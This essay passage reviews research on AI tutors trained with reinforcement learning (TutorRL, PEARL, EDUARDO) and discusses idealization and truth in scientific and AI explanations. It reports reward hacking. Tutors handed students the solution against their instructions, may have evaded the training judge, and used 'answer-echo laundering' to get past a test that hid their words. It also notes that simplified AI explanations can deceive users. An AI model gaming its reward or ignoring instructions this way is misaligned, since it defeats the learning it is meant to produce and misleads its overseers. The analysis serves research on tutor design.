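A reward for correct answers during practice would have favoured both kinds of AI over the textbook, but a reward based on the exam would have favoured neither. The harm was most likely caused by handover, giving the listener the solution instead of getting her to work it out. Many students with the ordinary chat asked for the answers. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but the large advantage students had with them in practice led to no measurable advantage in the exam.

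The students' own impressions would have been a poor guide to how much they had learned. Those who had used the ordinary chat did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who had received hints wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class for 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student had one lesson of each kind, with a test straight afterwards. The typical learning gain with the tutor was more than twice the gain in class. The researchers had designed the tutor around established teaching methods and given it worked solutions, so the result shows that a carefully designed tutor can outperform a good class, at least in the short term.

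Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found the opposite with adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without the assistant, this half averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. Programmers who had asked the assistant for explanations tended to do much better than those who had let it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may just have been keener to learn.

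Most of these tests used problems close to the ones people had practised. A student can solve another equation of the same type without being able to say why the method works, so the exam results are better evidence about a narrow form of ability 4 than about the other abilities on Hills's list.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In these trials, the AI helped people learn things that other people already understood. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried something harder in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (2025). They wanted to find out whether the best chess players could learn new chess ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

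They searched the program's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero, meaning that training the weaker version on some positions that illustrated the concept made it more likely to choose the stronger version's moves in others. They also discarded concepts that seemed too close to what human games already contained.

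Four of the world's leading grandmasters then solved a set of positions on their own. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and finally they solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or easier positions. The players' answers were also scored against AlphaZero's own moves. In the bird experiment, listeners scored in a similar way got credit for agreeing with the classifier's mistakes, but this is less of a worry here because AlphaZero plays so much better than the players.

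The grandmasters received no definition of any concept and no sentence they could repeat. They had to learn from examples and then apply whatever they learned to positions they hadn't seen, which is what Hills's fourth ability requires. The test didn't measure her second ability, because it scored their moves and not whether they could explain them.

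## Training a tutor on what its student can do alone

AlphaZero was never trained on the grandmasters' results, so it had no way to become a better teacher. A tutor can learn from its students' results, but this takes a lot of data. One training run for EDUARDO, a 2026 system, uses about 25,600 conversations and 410,000 attempts at test problems within half a day. Human students couldn't supply that many so quickly, so a second language model plays the student. Most of this research, which calls the explainer the "tutor" and the listener the "student", is about mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

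### Testing the student on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor that later work calls TutorRL. The tutor began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could solve about a quarter of the problems without help. The two discussed a problem for up to 16 turns. The student then tried the same problem eight times, with the whole conversation in front of it. A judge model also checked whether the tutor had given the solution away and whether it had talked like a good teacher. If the judge objected on either count, the tutor lost a fixed amount, λ:

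reward = share of right answers − λ (if the judge objects)

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained separate tutors with different values of λ. The solve rate in this table is the share of the student's attempts that were right.

| Penalty λ | Rise in the solve rate (points) | Dialogues that gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
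| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in nine out of ten dialogues, although it was instructed never to do so. The student could still see the tutor's words during the test, so it only had to copy the solution. Similarly, the boy in the house fire case could answer a question about the cause by repeating the fire chief's words if the chief were still there.

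The penalty λ needed to discourage the tutor from telling the student the solution depends on the problem. Suppose telling brings the student's solve rate to 95% and patient guidance brings it to 60%. Telling then earns more reward only if λ is below 0.35. On a harder problem, where guidance brings the solve rate to just 20%, telling earns more until λ reaches 0.75, but the same λ has to be used for both problems. At 1.0, a tutor that the judge catches can never earn more than one that passes. Yet the tutor trained at 1.0 gave away more solutions than the one trained at 0.75. Some of this difference may be chance. The tutor may also have learned to give away solutions in ways its training judge tended to miss, since a different model judged the final dialogues.

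One published dialogue shows how hard handover is to police. In the problem, someone presses the square root key instead of the square key and gets 9, and the student has to work out what the answer should have been. The number was 81, so the correct answer is 6,561. The tutor, trained with λ at 0.75, says the correct answer would have been 81. It adds that "we're not giving the answer away", asks the student for the answer, and congratulates the student for saying 81. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present this as an example of good guidance, even though the tutor gave away an answer and that answer was wrong.

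Forbidding a tutor to give away solutions doesn't make it teach, either. A tutor trained with only the judge, and no reward for right answers, gave away just 3.4% of solutions but raised the student's solve rate by only 7.6 points. LearnLM 2.0, Google's tutoring model, gave away 0.9% and raised the solve rate by 4.3 points.

The problem also arises outside mathematics. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes a tutor for groups of medical students. When its reward emphasised whether the group reached the right diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis early.

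### Scoring the teaching instead

A student can't copy its way through a test that it never takes. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, trained a tutor without testing the student afterwards. A judge model reads the whole conversation and scores it on eight points:

- mathematical accuracy
- not giving the answer away
- completeness
- keeping the amount of information manageable
- guiding questions
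- getting the student to reflect
- adapting to the student
- encouragement.

For each problem, the tutor has eight conversations with the same simulated student. Training compares the conversations on each point separately before averaging, so that a point on which scores vary widely doesn't dominate the result.

The judge learned from 803,000 ratings and explanations based on the verdicts of a larger model, Gemini 3 Pro. It agreed with experienced teachers about which of two dialogues was better in 82% of 300 pairs. With training, the tutor's average score from an outside model rose from 69 to 84 out of 100, and its score for getting students to reflect rose from 37 to 83. Teachers who didn't know which tutor was which preferred the trained version in 64% of comparisons and the original in 31%. More often than not, they still preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had no such training,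 to the trained tutor.

At first, the training also lengthened lessons from about 7 rounds to 17, because the scores didn't penalize length. Adding a length penalty brought them back to about 7.

PEARL treats handover more carefully than TutorRL does. Its judge penalizes direct explanation only when it comes too early, and may allow it once the student has made a real effort and is still stuck. But the reward depends on what the tutor does, so a conversation that scores highly on all eight points earns the same reward whether or not the student can then solve the next problem.

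### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) went back to testing the student in *The Assistance Dilemma*, but changed the test. The title refers to an old difficulty in teaching. A student who gets too little help stays stuck, but if the tutor does too much of the work, the student learns nothing. Their system, EDUARDO, uses the same student model as TutorRL and keeps it "frozen", so training changes only the tutor. The student is not told to act confused, so its mistakes are real.

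Each round of training works like this:

1. The student tries a variant of the problem 16 times before any tutoring, which gives its starting solve rate.
2. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem. The tutor doesn't see the variant and has no answer key.
3. A program replaces everything the tutor said with the word "(hidden)".
4. The student rereads what is left, which is its own side of the conversation, and tries the variant another 16 times.

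Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the variants by changing the numbers or the story and keeping the method. In one original problem, the student must find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. The variant uses 34,034, for which the sum is 50. Remembering only "53" doesn't help a student with the variant. However, the two numbers share four of their five prime factors, so a student that wrote out the factors of the first has done much of the work for the second.

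The reward starts from the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved, as in the simulatability tests. If the solve rate rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the student has improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so the gain is 0.25. A rise from 0.80 to 0.85 also gives a gain of 0.25, because both rises remove a quarter of the failures. If the student gets worse, the reward is the change in solve rate, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 gives a reward of −0.10. Long replies and long private reasoning by the tutor reduce a positive gain.

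The tutor also has to meet two pass-or-fail conditions, which Macina and colleagues call gates. A judge model votes three times on each. The first gate requires that everything the tutor says is correct and that it leaves none of the student's mistakes uncorrected. The second forbids handover, so the tutor fails if it states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the whole solution so that only arithmetic remains. It still fails if it phrases the key step as a question. A tutor that fails either gate gets −0.2, however much the student improved.

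The gates are not entirely new, since TutorRL also had a version with a fixed penalty, but the test is different. In TutorRL, telling the student the answer raised the student's score, and the penalty had to outweigh that gain. Macina and colleagues test the student on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden, so telling should bring no advantage, and they could use the same settings for tutors of four different sizes.

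The test hides the tutor's words, but during development tutors got around this by telling the student the answer and having the student repeat it in the lines that stay visible. Macina and colleagues call this "answer-echo laundering". Their first gate now also fails a tutor that dictates sentences for the student to repeat.

Handover rates from different studies are hard to compare, because each judge has its own rules. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the solution away in 29% of dialogues. Macina and colleagues reported 93% for the same model.

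### Telling scored as well as teaching

To test what each part of the method contributes, Macina and colleagues trained four versions of the smallest tutor, which has 4 billion parameters. One used the full method, and the others each lacked one part. They measured gains and handover on 494 new problems. They also had each version write the next reply in conversations led by human teachers. Half of the conversations came from the MathDial collection, in which language models played the students, and half from the learning platform Eedi, where the students were real pupils. A model trained to recognise good teaching then compared the tutors' replies with the teachers' own.

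| Version | Gain | Handover | Preferred to the teacher, MathDial | Preferred to the teacher, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% | 72% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% | 74% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% | 59% |
| Tested on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% | 65% |

The gains are practically the same, since each has a margin of error of about 0.04. But without the gates, the tutor gave the student the solution in 61% of dialogues, about twice as often as with them. The student improved by roughly the same amount whether it worked out the solution or copied it.

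So the transfer test removed the advantage of giving away the solution, but it didn't reward the tutor for stopping. If two ways of talking earn the same reward, training doesn't push the tutor from one to the other, and language models start with a strong habit of answering questions. Before training, one of the larger tutors gave away the solution in 98% of dialogues. For this student, "can solve a similar problem" and "worked out the solution itself" are different targets in practice, because training produced tutors that scored the same on the first but very differently on the second.

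The 13% in the third row is not reliable evidence for leaving the tutor's words visible. More than a quarter of that tutor's turns reached the student empty because its private reasoning had used up the space, and an empty message can't give away the solution. The tutor in the last row had both gates but gave away the solution more often than the tutor with the full method, and the judge model rated its replies lower on both collections. Using a new problem therefore seems to have improved the teaching, even though it made no difference to the gain.

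These comparisons rest on one training run per version, at one size. The difference between 31% and 61% is much too large to come from the choice of test problems, but another run of the same method might have given a different result. Macina and colleagues say that the ablation, an experiment that removes one part at a time, identifies what each part affects but doesn't establish that each is necessary.

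The gain is also a poor measure for distinguishing between tutors in general. All the competent ones, including Google's Gemini models, scored between 0.19 and 0.29. TutorRL's tutor still scored 0.13, even though it handed over 83% of solutions by this judge's count. The student evidently benefits a good deal from rereading its own attempts, whichever tutor it has been talking to.

### What the trained tutor does differently

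The largest EDUARDO tutor, with 27 billion parameters, gave away the solution in 9% of dialogues both before and after training. Its gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The share of its replies that the judging model rated above the human teacher's rose from 82% to 89% on MathDial but fell from 84% to 82% on Eedi.

The results were clearer on a third benchmark, TutorMoments, which Zhang, Ross and colleagues introduce in *When Help is Unhelpful*. It replays moments from real tutoring sessions and tests whether the help suits the moment. Macina and colleagues ran it with a student model not used in training and with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Gemini had written the variants but was not used for the reward. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tutor's score rose from 0.60 to 0.96 for supporting the student step by step, from 0.52 to 0.76 for avoiding too much help, and from 0.31 to 0.44 for rigour. Claude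 Opus 4.8 scored 0.83, 0.67 and 0.48 with the same plain instructions. When the instructions spelled out what the benchmark rewards, Claude's rigour score rose to 0.92, but EDUARDO's rose only to 0.67. A strong general model can apparently teach quite well when its instructions describe good teaching.

The tutor's behavior changed a great deal. Explaining fell from 18.5% of its moves to 3.9%, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and requests for the student to justify its statements rose from 9.0% to 21.8%.

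The reward doesn't include justification, and Macina and colleagues regard the increase as a behavior that emerged from training. Their explanation is plausible. A student that has to say why a step works writes down reasoning that remains after the tutor's words are hidden. But the comparison was between the original model and the fully trained one, so it can't separate the effect of hiding the tutor's words from the effect of the gates. When a tutor may no longer explain or supply answers, its other moves have to make up a larger share of what it does. The tutor's instructions during training also included the claim that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words, which is close to telling the tutor to ask for justification.

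After the training, the tutor also stopped asking the student to go and work on something independently. Human tutors do this to withdraw their support gradually, and students benefit over several problems. Each EDUARDO conversation covers only one problem before the test, so the tutor gets no extra reward for time the student spends working alone. Training on a series of problems, with the test at the end, might restore this behavior.

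Encouragement stayed at about 2% of moves. It doesn't change a student model's solve rate enough to affect the reward, but a discouraged twelve-year-old may need it more than another guiding question.

### The account, the test or the student

If understanding is an ability, a test on new problems should distinguish students who understand from those who only copied. It didn't here, and the problem could be with the account of understanding, the test or the simulated student.

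The ability accounts hold up fairly well here. If a student that copied a solution can solve the variant as often as one that worked it out, the two have the same ability as far as anyone has measured, and Hills could accept that. But the test covers only a narrow version of one of the six abilities on her list, drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. The student didn't have to explain the method afterwards. The student that had to justify its steps might have done this better than the one that copied, and the gain would not have reflected that difference.

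The test is more open to criticism. One of the original problems asks how many triangles with whole-number sides and an even perimeter have two sides of 5 and 2,008. The answer is 4. In the variant, the two sides are 7 and 2,024, and the answer is 6. Both answers are one less than the shorter given side, so a student that spotted this pattern could pass without knowing what limits the third side of a triangle. Asking for an odd perimeter in the variant would catch this, because the answer would then be 7. EDUARDO's variants deliberately keep the method the same, so a student can use a copied solution as a worked example, and language models are good at following one with new numbers.

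Yet a test on similar problems can be enough when the students are people. The Turkish high school students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in an exam on similar problems, while those who had received hints did not. *The Effortless Trap* (2026) attributes such results to the AI doing the part of the work that students learn from. The comparison isn't perfect, because those students could ask for answers, but it suggests that the problem comes mostly from the simulated student.

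A frozen model doesn't learn from a conversation as a pupil does. It keeps only the text, but that text, including its own lines, remains available to it word for word. The model therefore loses nothing by copying down a dictated solution, whereas a pupil who does the same may have forgotten it by the next morning.

In their survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) distinguish several ways a simulated student can be realistic. The student can sound like a pupil, make a pupil's mistakes, or change as a pupil would when the tutor does something different. A reward for teaching depends on the last of these, which seems to be missing here.

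Simulated students often fail on the simpler points as well. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, had models predict what real middle school pupils would say next in conversations with a tutor. When a pupil had made a mistake, GPT-4.1, with instructions adapted from TutorRL's student, made the same mistake only 2% of the time and was mostly right instead. Small models trained on real conversations sounded much more like pupils but still reproduced at most 8% of the mistakes. The student in EDUARDO is a weaker model that does get most of the problems wrong, though not necessarily for the reasons a thirteen-year-old would.

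Improving the simulated student may improve the tutor trained on it. In a small chess experiment, *StudentSim* (2026) rewarded a tutor according to the move that a simulated student chose after reading its advice. Competitive players rated this tutor above one trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student. However, the players only rated the advice, and nobody learned chess from it. As in TutorRL, the simulated student could also still see the advice when it chose its move.

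Only tests with people can show whether any of these tutors leaves its students able to do more alone, and such tests are scarce. Of the 88 studies Adak and colleagues examined, ten measured learning in people, and only one of the ten tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. EDUARDO has had no human students. A school could provide a suitable test quite easily. For example, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, checked whether pupils got the first question of the next unit right. One group could use the tutor trained with the gates and another the tutor trained without them. Testing both groups a week later on similar and less similar problems would help show how much of the problem is due to the test and how much to the student.

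A more lifelike student could also make the handover gate less necessary. Telling is sometimes good teaching. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites research in which tutors' explanations worked best after a student had got stuck. Ai2, one of the institutes behind TutorMoments, criticises benchmarks that reward tutors for never giving an answer away, whatever the student needs. EDUARDO's gate partly allows for this by letting the tutor name a method once the student has made an attempt, but it applies the same rule to every student. If a simulated student forgot what it had only copied and remembered explanations it had been ready for, its results on later problems would reward the tutor for explaining at the right moment and penalise it for explaining too soon.

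## Whether understanding must be true

EDUARDO penalises its tutor for any false statement. The same rule would penalise most physics teachers, who tell pupils that gas molecules take up no room and never attract one another. This isn't true of any real gas, but pupils who accept it can work out how heating or squeezing a gas changes its pressure, and they seem to understand gases better than before. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealization. They disagree about whether understanding can contain idealizations, and an examiner has to decide whether to take marks off for them.

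### How much has to be true

Most philosophers think that understanding why something happened is factive, just as knowledge is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Pritchard's example of someone who blames an arsonist for a house fire that faulty wiring caused. She doesn't understand why her house burned down, however well her story fits together. Baumberger (2011), in *Types of understanding*, distinguishes understanding a theory from using it to understand the world. Chemists once thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. A historian can understand that theory, but nobody can use it to understand combustion. So a listener can do well on a test about an explanation and still not understand what it was meant to explain.

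Lynne Rudder Baker was one of the few to disagree. She held that to understand why something happened is to know what happened and to make reasonable sense of it. But people can make sense of things very badly. For example, a self-proclaimed psychic might see a stranger trip and believe his powers caused the fall. His family humours him, so he has some reason to believe in those powers, but he doesn't understand why the stranger fell.

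It is harder to say how much truth is needed to understand a whole subject. On the strictest view, a person understands a subject only if everything she believes about it is true, which would disqualify nearly every expert. Kvanvig compromises by requiring her central beliefs to be true but allowing some of her peripheral ones to be false. He then has to say which beliefs are central. It also seems harsh to deny that someone understands a large subject because one central belief is false, when she is right about everything else.

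Catherine Elgin thinks that even central beliefs can be false. One of her examples is a seven-year-old who believes that human beings descended from apes. Biologists would say that humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that wasn't strictly an ape, but the child is surely better off than someone who thinks humans didn't evolve at all. Copernicus, likewise, believed that the Earth goes round the sun in a circle. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and astronomers have since revised Kepler. Each of them understood the planets better than the last, and nobody claims that the series has reached the truth. (Dellsén, who treats accuracy as a matter of degree, can say the same without calling any of these beliefs true.)

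A defender of Kvanvig could answer that the child understands evolution only as far as she is roughly right, in thinking that humans come from earlier animals much like apes. If she pictures the ancestor as a chimpanzee, her mistake will make it hard for her to say why there are still chimpanzees.

Linda Zagzebski allows still more falsehood, because the truth can take too much effort. Falling objects near the Earth speed up by 32 feet per second every second, if we ignore the pull of everything except the Earth. Including the pull of the moon, the sun and other bodies would make the figure more accurate but less useful for most purposes. This is sensible for falling objects, but a view on which none of a person's beliefs need be true has odd results. Two people who contradicted each other on every point could understand a subject equally well, and so could someone with a consistent, drug-induced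 delusion. Students also take back claims to understanding after a bad grade ("I thought I understood this"), which would make little sense if being wrong didn't matter.

Elgin's own account is less vulnerable to these objections. Bloomfield (2026) explains in *Understanding: reframing automation and assurance* that Elgin requires the whole body of information to be grounded in fact and to respond to evidence, even if some sentences in it are false. She calls such sentences "felicitous falsehoods" when they help people see what matters.

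### What the falsehood does

The simplest law of gases relates pressure (P) to volume (V), temperature (T) and the amount of gas in moles (n), with a constant, R:

P = nRT / V

Physicists derive it by assuming that molecules don't interact. The van der Waals equation corrects for this with two further numbers, b for the room the molecules take up and a for how strongly they attract one another:

P = nRT / (V − nb) − an² / V²

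For one mole of carbon dioxide in one litre at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm day, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres. Allowing for the size of the molecules raises this to 25.7, and allowing for their attraction then lowers it to 22.1.

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Ideal gas law too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 litres | 1.001 atm | 0.996 atm | 0.4% |
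| 1 litre | 24.6 atm | 22.1 atm | 11% |
| 0.1 litres | 246 atm | about 70 atm | about 250% |

In a tenth of a litre, some of the carbon dioxide would turn to liquid, which it could not do if its molecules never attracted one another.

Michael Strevens holds that scientists use the falsehood to mark a factor that makes no difference. In 24.6 litres the molecules are so far apart that their attraction hardly affects the pressure. A physicist who sets the attraction to zero tells everyone who knows the convention that they can ignore it. On this view, "the molecules don't attract one another" is a good idealization in a large container but a bad one in a small container, where the attraction lowers the pressure by 3.6 atmospheres.

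Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, think that even this gives falsehood too much credit. Physicists can derive a more accurate law without pretending that molecules ignore one another. For one mole, it looks like this:

PV / RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

The B term covers interactions between pairs of molecules, the C term covers groups of three, and so on. If the van der Waals equation is right about carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, B is about −0.10 litres. The B term is then −0.10 in a one-litre container and only −0.004 in 24.6 litres, and the later terms are smaller still. Anyone who does this calculation learns from true or nearly true premises that interactions hardly matter in the large container. Sullivan and Khalifa conclude that the false assumption just saves work and makes the point easier to notice, and that any understanding people get comes from the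 parts that are approximately true.

An obvious objection is that the false assumption did help people understand, because many would never have noticed without it that interactions don't matter. Sullivan and Khalifa reply with a silly idealization. In their example, some people can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by imagining that gas particles are a community of thinking beings who have banished Einstein. The story leads them to a truth, but it would be strange to say it has the kind of value that evidence and sound reasoning have.

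Insa Lawler defends a related position, that scientists extract truths from their idealizations and that only those truths are part of what they understand. Unlike Sullivan and Khalifa, she allows that the falsehoods can have value of their own in inquiry.

This is a good account of what physicists understand, but an AI's training depends on the listeners available, and few pupils could follow the longer derivation. For them, the convenient falsehood may be the only way to learn the truth about large containers. A reward based on what pupils can do after the explanation will favour the falsehood, however philosophers classify its contribution.

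Angela Potochnik offers a harder case, which Fleisher (2022) retells in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for bats that haven't. Biologists explain how this habit could evolve with a model in which bats share with those that have shared with them, so that sharing benefits a bat in the long run. The model assumes that bats reproduce asexually and that there are infinitely many of them. Sexual reproduction and chance do affect which traits spread, so these assumptions don't mark irrelevant factors. The model leaves both factors out because their effects would hide the pattern that biologists want to see.

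Potochnik and Strevens may still be closer than this suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they seem to be explaining different things. Potochnik has in mind the behaviour of a particular gas in its container, in full detail, while Strevens wants to explain only *that* the gas expanded. Similarly, the size of the colony may be irrelevant to why sharing can be beneficial at all, but crucial to why it spread in one cave and died out in another. An examiner therefore has to settle which question the explanation should answer before deciding which falsehoods an explainer may use.

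### Three rewards for an explanation of pressure

Suppose the examiner wants listeners to understand the pressure of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in containers of 20 litres or more. The reward could depend on whether every sentence of the explanation is true, on whether its central claims are true, or on whether the listener's predictions come within 1% of the right pressure.

One explainer says that gas molecules fly about without attracting one another, and that their impacts on the walls produce the pressure. Halving the volume makes the molecules hit the walls twice as often, so the pressure doubles. Another explainer says, wrongly, that the molecules hardly move and instead push their neighbours away like tiny springs, pushing harder when squeezed together. This fits how a bicycle pump feels with a thumb over the end, and it also gives the right numbers. Isaac Newton showed in 1687 that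 if the push between neighbours doubles whenever the distance between them halves, halving the volume of the gas doubles its pressure. He left open whether real gases work this way. To account for temperature as well, the explainer need only add that the push grows in proportion to it.

| What the explainer says | Every sentence true | Central claims true | Predictions within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
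| Molecules fly about and don't attract one another | Fails | Passes, if attraction isn't central | Passes |
| Molecules fly about almost as if they didn't attract one another | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Molecules stay put and push their neighbours away | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Gases have pressure, and their molecules attract one another | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Checking every sentence for truth wrongly penalizes the textbook explanation and passes two true remarks that don't teach anyone to predict anything. The second remark could even mislead, because a listener who hears about attraction will probably assume that it matters in a large container. But the textbook explanation would pass if it just added the words "almost as if". Strict truth is therefore an easier standard to meet than Elgin's examples suggest, at least for an explainer that knows how good its approximation is.

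If the reward depends only on whether the central claims are true, the textbook explanation passes and the springs explanation fails. But somebody has to list the central claims, and the right list depends on the size of the container. An examiner who treats attraction as peripheral because it matters little at 20 litres will also give full marks to the same false claim about attraction at one litre, where attraction is the main reason the law goes wrong. The explainer also loses no marks for falsehoods the examiner considers unimportant, such as an invented story about how Robert Boyle discovered the law.

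Accurate predictions are much easier to mark, and rewarding them doesn't penalize useful idealizations. But such a reward can't distinguish an explanation in which gas molecules fly about from one in which they act like springs. Asking more questions helps. For example, suppose someone opens a bottle of perfume in a room with perfectly still air, and the examiner asks whether the smell will reach the far wall. It will, because the molecules wander, but a listener who thinks that each molecule stays between its neighbours ought to say no. An explainer could patch the false explanation by calling perfume molecules an exception, but enough such questions should make patching harder than telling the truth.

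If the examiner asks only about pressure, though, the listener who believes in springs will get full marks without understanding why squeezing a gas raises its pressure. Factivity matters in practice in this case. The examiner could also ask the listener how sure she is that the molecules are moving, and score that belief along with her predictions. The textbook explanation would then earn full marks and the spring explanation wouldn't, and nobody would have to check whether each sentence was literally true.

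### Simplified explanations of AI systems

There is much the same argument about AI systems that make decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. These systems are often too complicated for anyone to follow, so researchers explain their decisions with simpler models. One widely used method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a loan application, perhaps with a different salary or a smaller debt, and runs the original system on each one. It then fits a simple formula to the resulting decisions, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real application, and reports which features counted most. In a well-known demonstration, LIME showed that a program for telling wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background.

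The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has said that such explanations "must be wrong", because if the simple model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. Boris Babic and colleagues call these explanations "fool's gold", because they give people reasons that may have had nothing to do with the decision.

Fleisher accepts that the simple model works differently from the original and sometimes gives different outputs, but he thinks it can still provide real understanding. The ideal gas law also misdescribes gases and makes some wrong predictions. He thinks LIME, like a scientific idealization, makes the system simple enough to grasp, shows which factors made little difference, and picks out the patterns people care about. For example, an applicant wants to know about her debts and has no use for a neural network's internal arithmetic.

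Fleisher says these are signs of a good idealization, not proof of one, since a false model can also be simple. The model also has to predict well, among other things. Even then, Newton's springs would meet these standards rather well if they were judged only on pressure. So Fleisher's argument defeats the claim that simplified explanations can't, in principle, give understanding, but it doesn't establish which ones do.

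Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, tries to distinguish the falsehoods that matter in a model from those that don't. She compares the gas law with a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To reduce computation, the Dutch model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. This simplification overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed it. Both models contain falsehoods, but the Dutch one distorted something that mattered for its purpose.

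Borrowing from Strevens, Sullivan considers several tests of whether a simplified explanation distorts only what makes no difference. One test is whether the simple model gives the same answers as the original. She cites work in which the best method agreed with the original about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. But agreement isn't enough, since two systems can reach the same answers for different reasons. A stricter test is to remove every feature that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the original system still makes the same decision. If LIME's explanation lists only debt and income as relevant, the bank's system should still refuse the loan without the applicant's age and postcode. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested LIME in exactly this way. But researchers have built systems in which LIME and a similar method, SHAP, failed to reveal the most important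 feature, so she doubts that either would pass reliably.

She also thinks that explanations often fail because they serve one purpose and people take them to serve another. Suppose a bank's system refuses a woman a loan mainly because she is a woman, and the explanation she receives is that she would have got it with a smaller debt. This may be true, and it could be useful as advice, since she can reduce her debt but can't change how the system treats women. But it is badly misleading if she takes it as the reason for the refusal. Questions about debts alone would never reveal her mistake to an examiner, but asking her whether a man with the same finances would have got the loan probably would.

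Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, is more willing to drop the requirement of truth. He proposes that developers stop calling these outputs explanations and ask whether they help people understand the system. People show that understanding by using the system successfully and predicting what it will do. A simple model need only be "true enough", in Elgin's phrase. He argues that many what-if claims can't be checked, so we shouldn't require them to be true. This argument is weaker for AI systems than for historical events such as wars, because an examiner can rerun an AI system to check such claims.

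Páez's test is still demanding. He reports an experiment in which people who saw contrasting cases ("with a lower value, the advice would have been different") predicted a system's advice no better than people who saw no explanation. People who saw rules became better at naming the factor that had decided a case, but not at predicting the advice in new cases. By Páez's standard, neither kind of explanation gave people much understanding, whether or not it was true.

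More recent work has moved from whether explanations are accurate to what people do with them. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people trust explanations too readily, so even an explanation that follows the field's recommended practice can deceive them. A user study by the same researchers demonstrates this. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, distinguishes deliberate from unintended deception, and attributes the problem to organisations' priorities and people's biases as well as the limits of the methods. Explanations also contradict one another. LIME and SHAP can rank different features as the most important in the same decision, and Fleisher (2023), in *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, describes this as one of the biggest problems for these methods. Sullivan suggests that several imperfect models might together show what no single one can, as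 chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond. She adds that this may suit engineers better than loan applicants, who are likely to find several explanations confusing.

### Telling the listener where it fails

Pritchard's answer to Elgin is that people who use the ideal gas law needn't believe it, since they can treat it as a useful fiction. A scientist who took it for the literal truth would understand gases less well than colleagues who treat it as a fiction. So perhaps an explainer may say false things as long as it tells the listener that they are false and where they stop working.

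Sullivan thinks the gas law succeeds partly because the physicists who use it know where its idealizations are, but most people who receive an explanation from an AI system don't know which parts of it are idealized. She wants explanations to make their limits clear and researchers to check whether people have noticed those limits.

A vague warning won't do. If the explainer earns marks for admitting that it has simplified, it can end every answer with the same sentence. Suppose the examiner asks how sure the listener is that the gas law's prediction for carbon dioxide is right to within 1%, once for 24.6 litres and once for one litre. The law is good enough in the large container and not in the small one. With the squared penalty from the overheating engine, three listeners might score like this:

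| What the listener heard about limits | Confidence, 24.6 litres | Confidence, 1 litre | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| "This is only a simplification" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| "Below about ten litres, the error is more than 1%" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The vague warning helps a little by making the listener less sure of everything, but the specific warning helps far more because it leaves her confident where she should be. An explainer has a reason to give the specific warning only if the examiner asks about containers on both sides of the limit.

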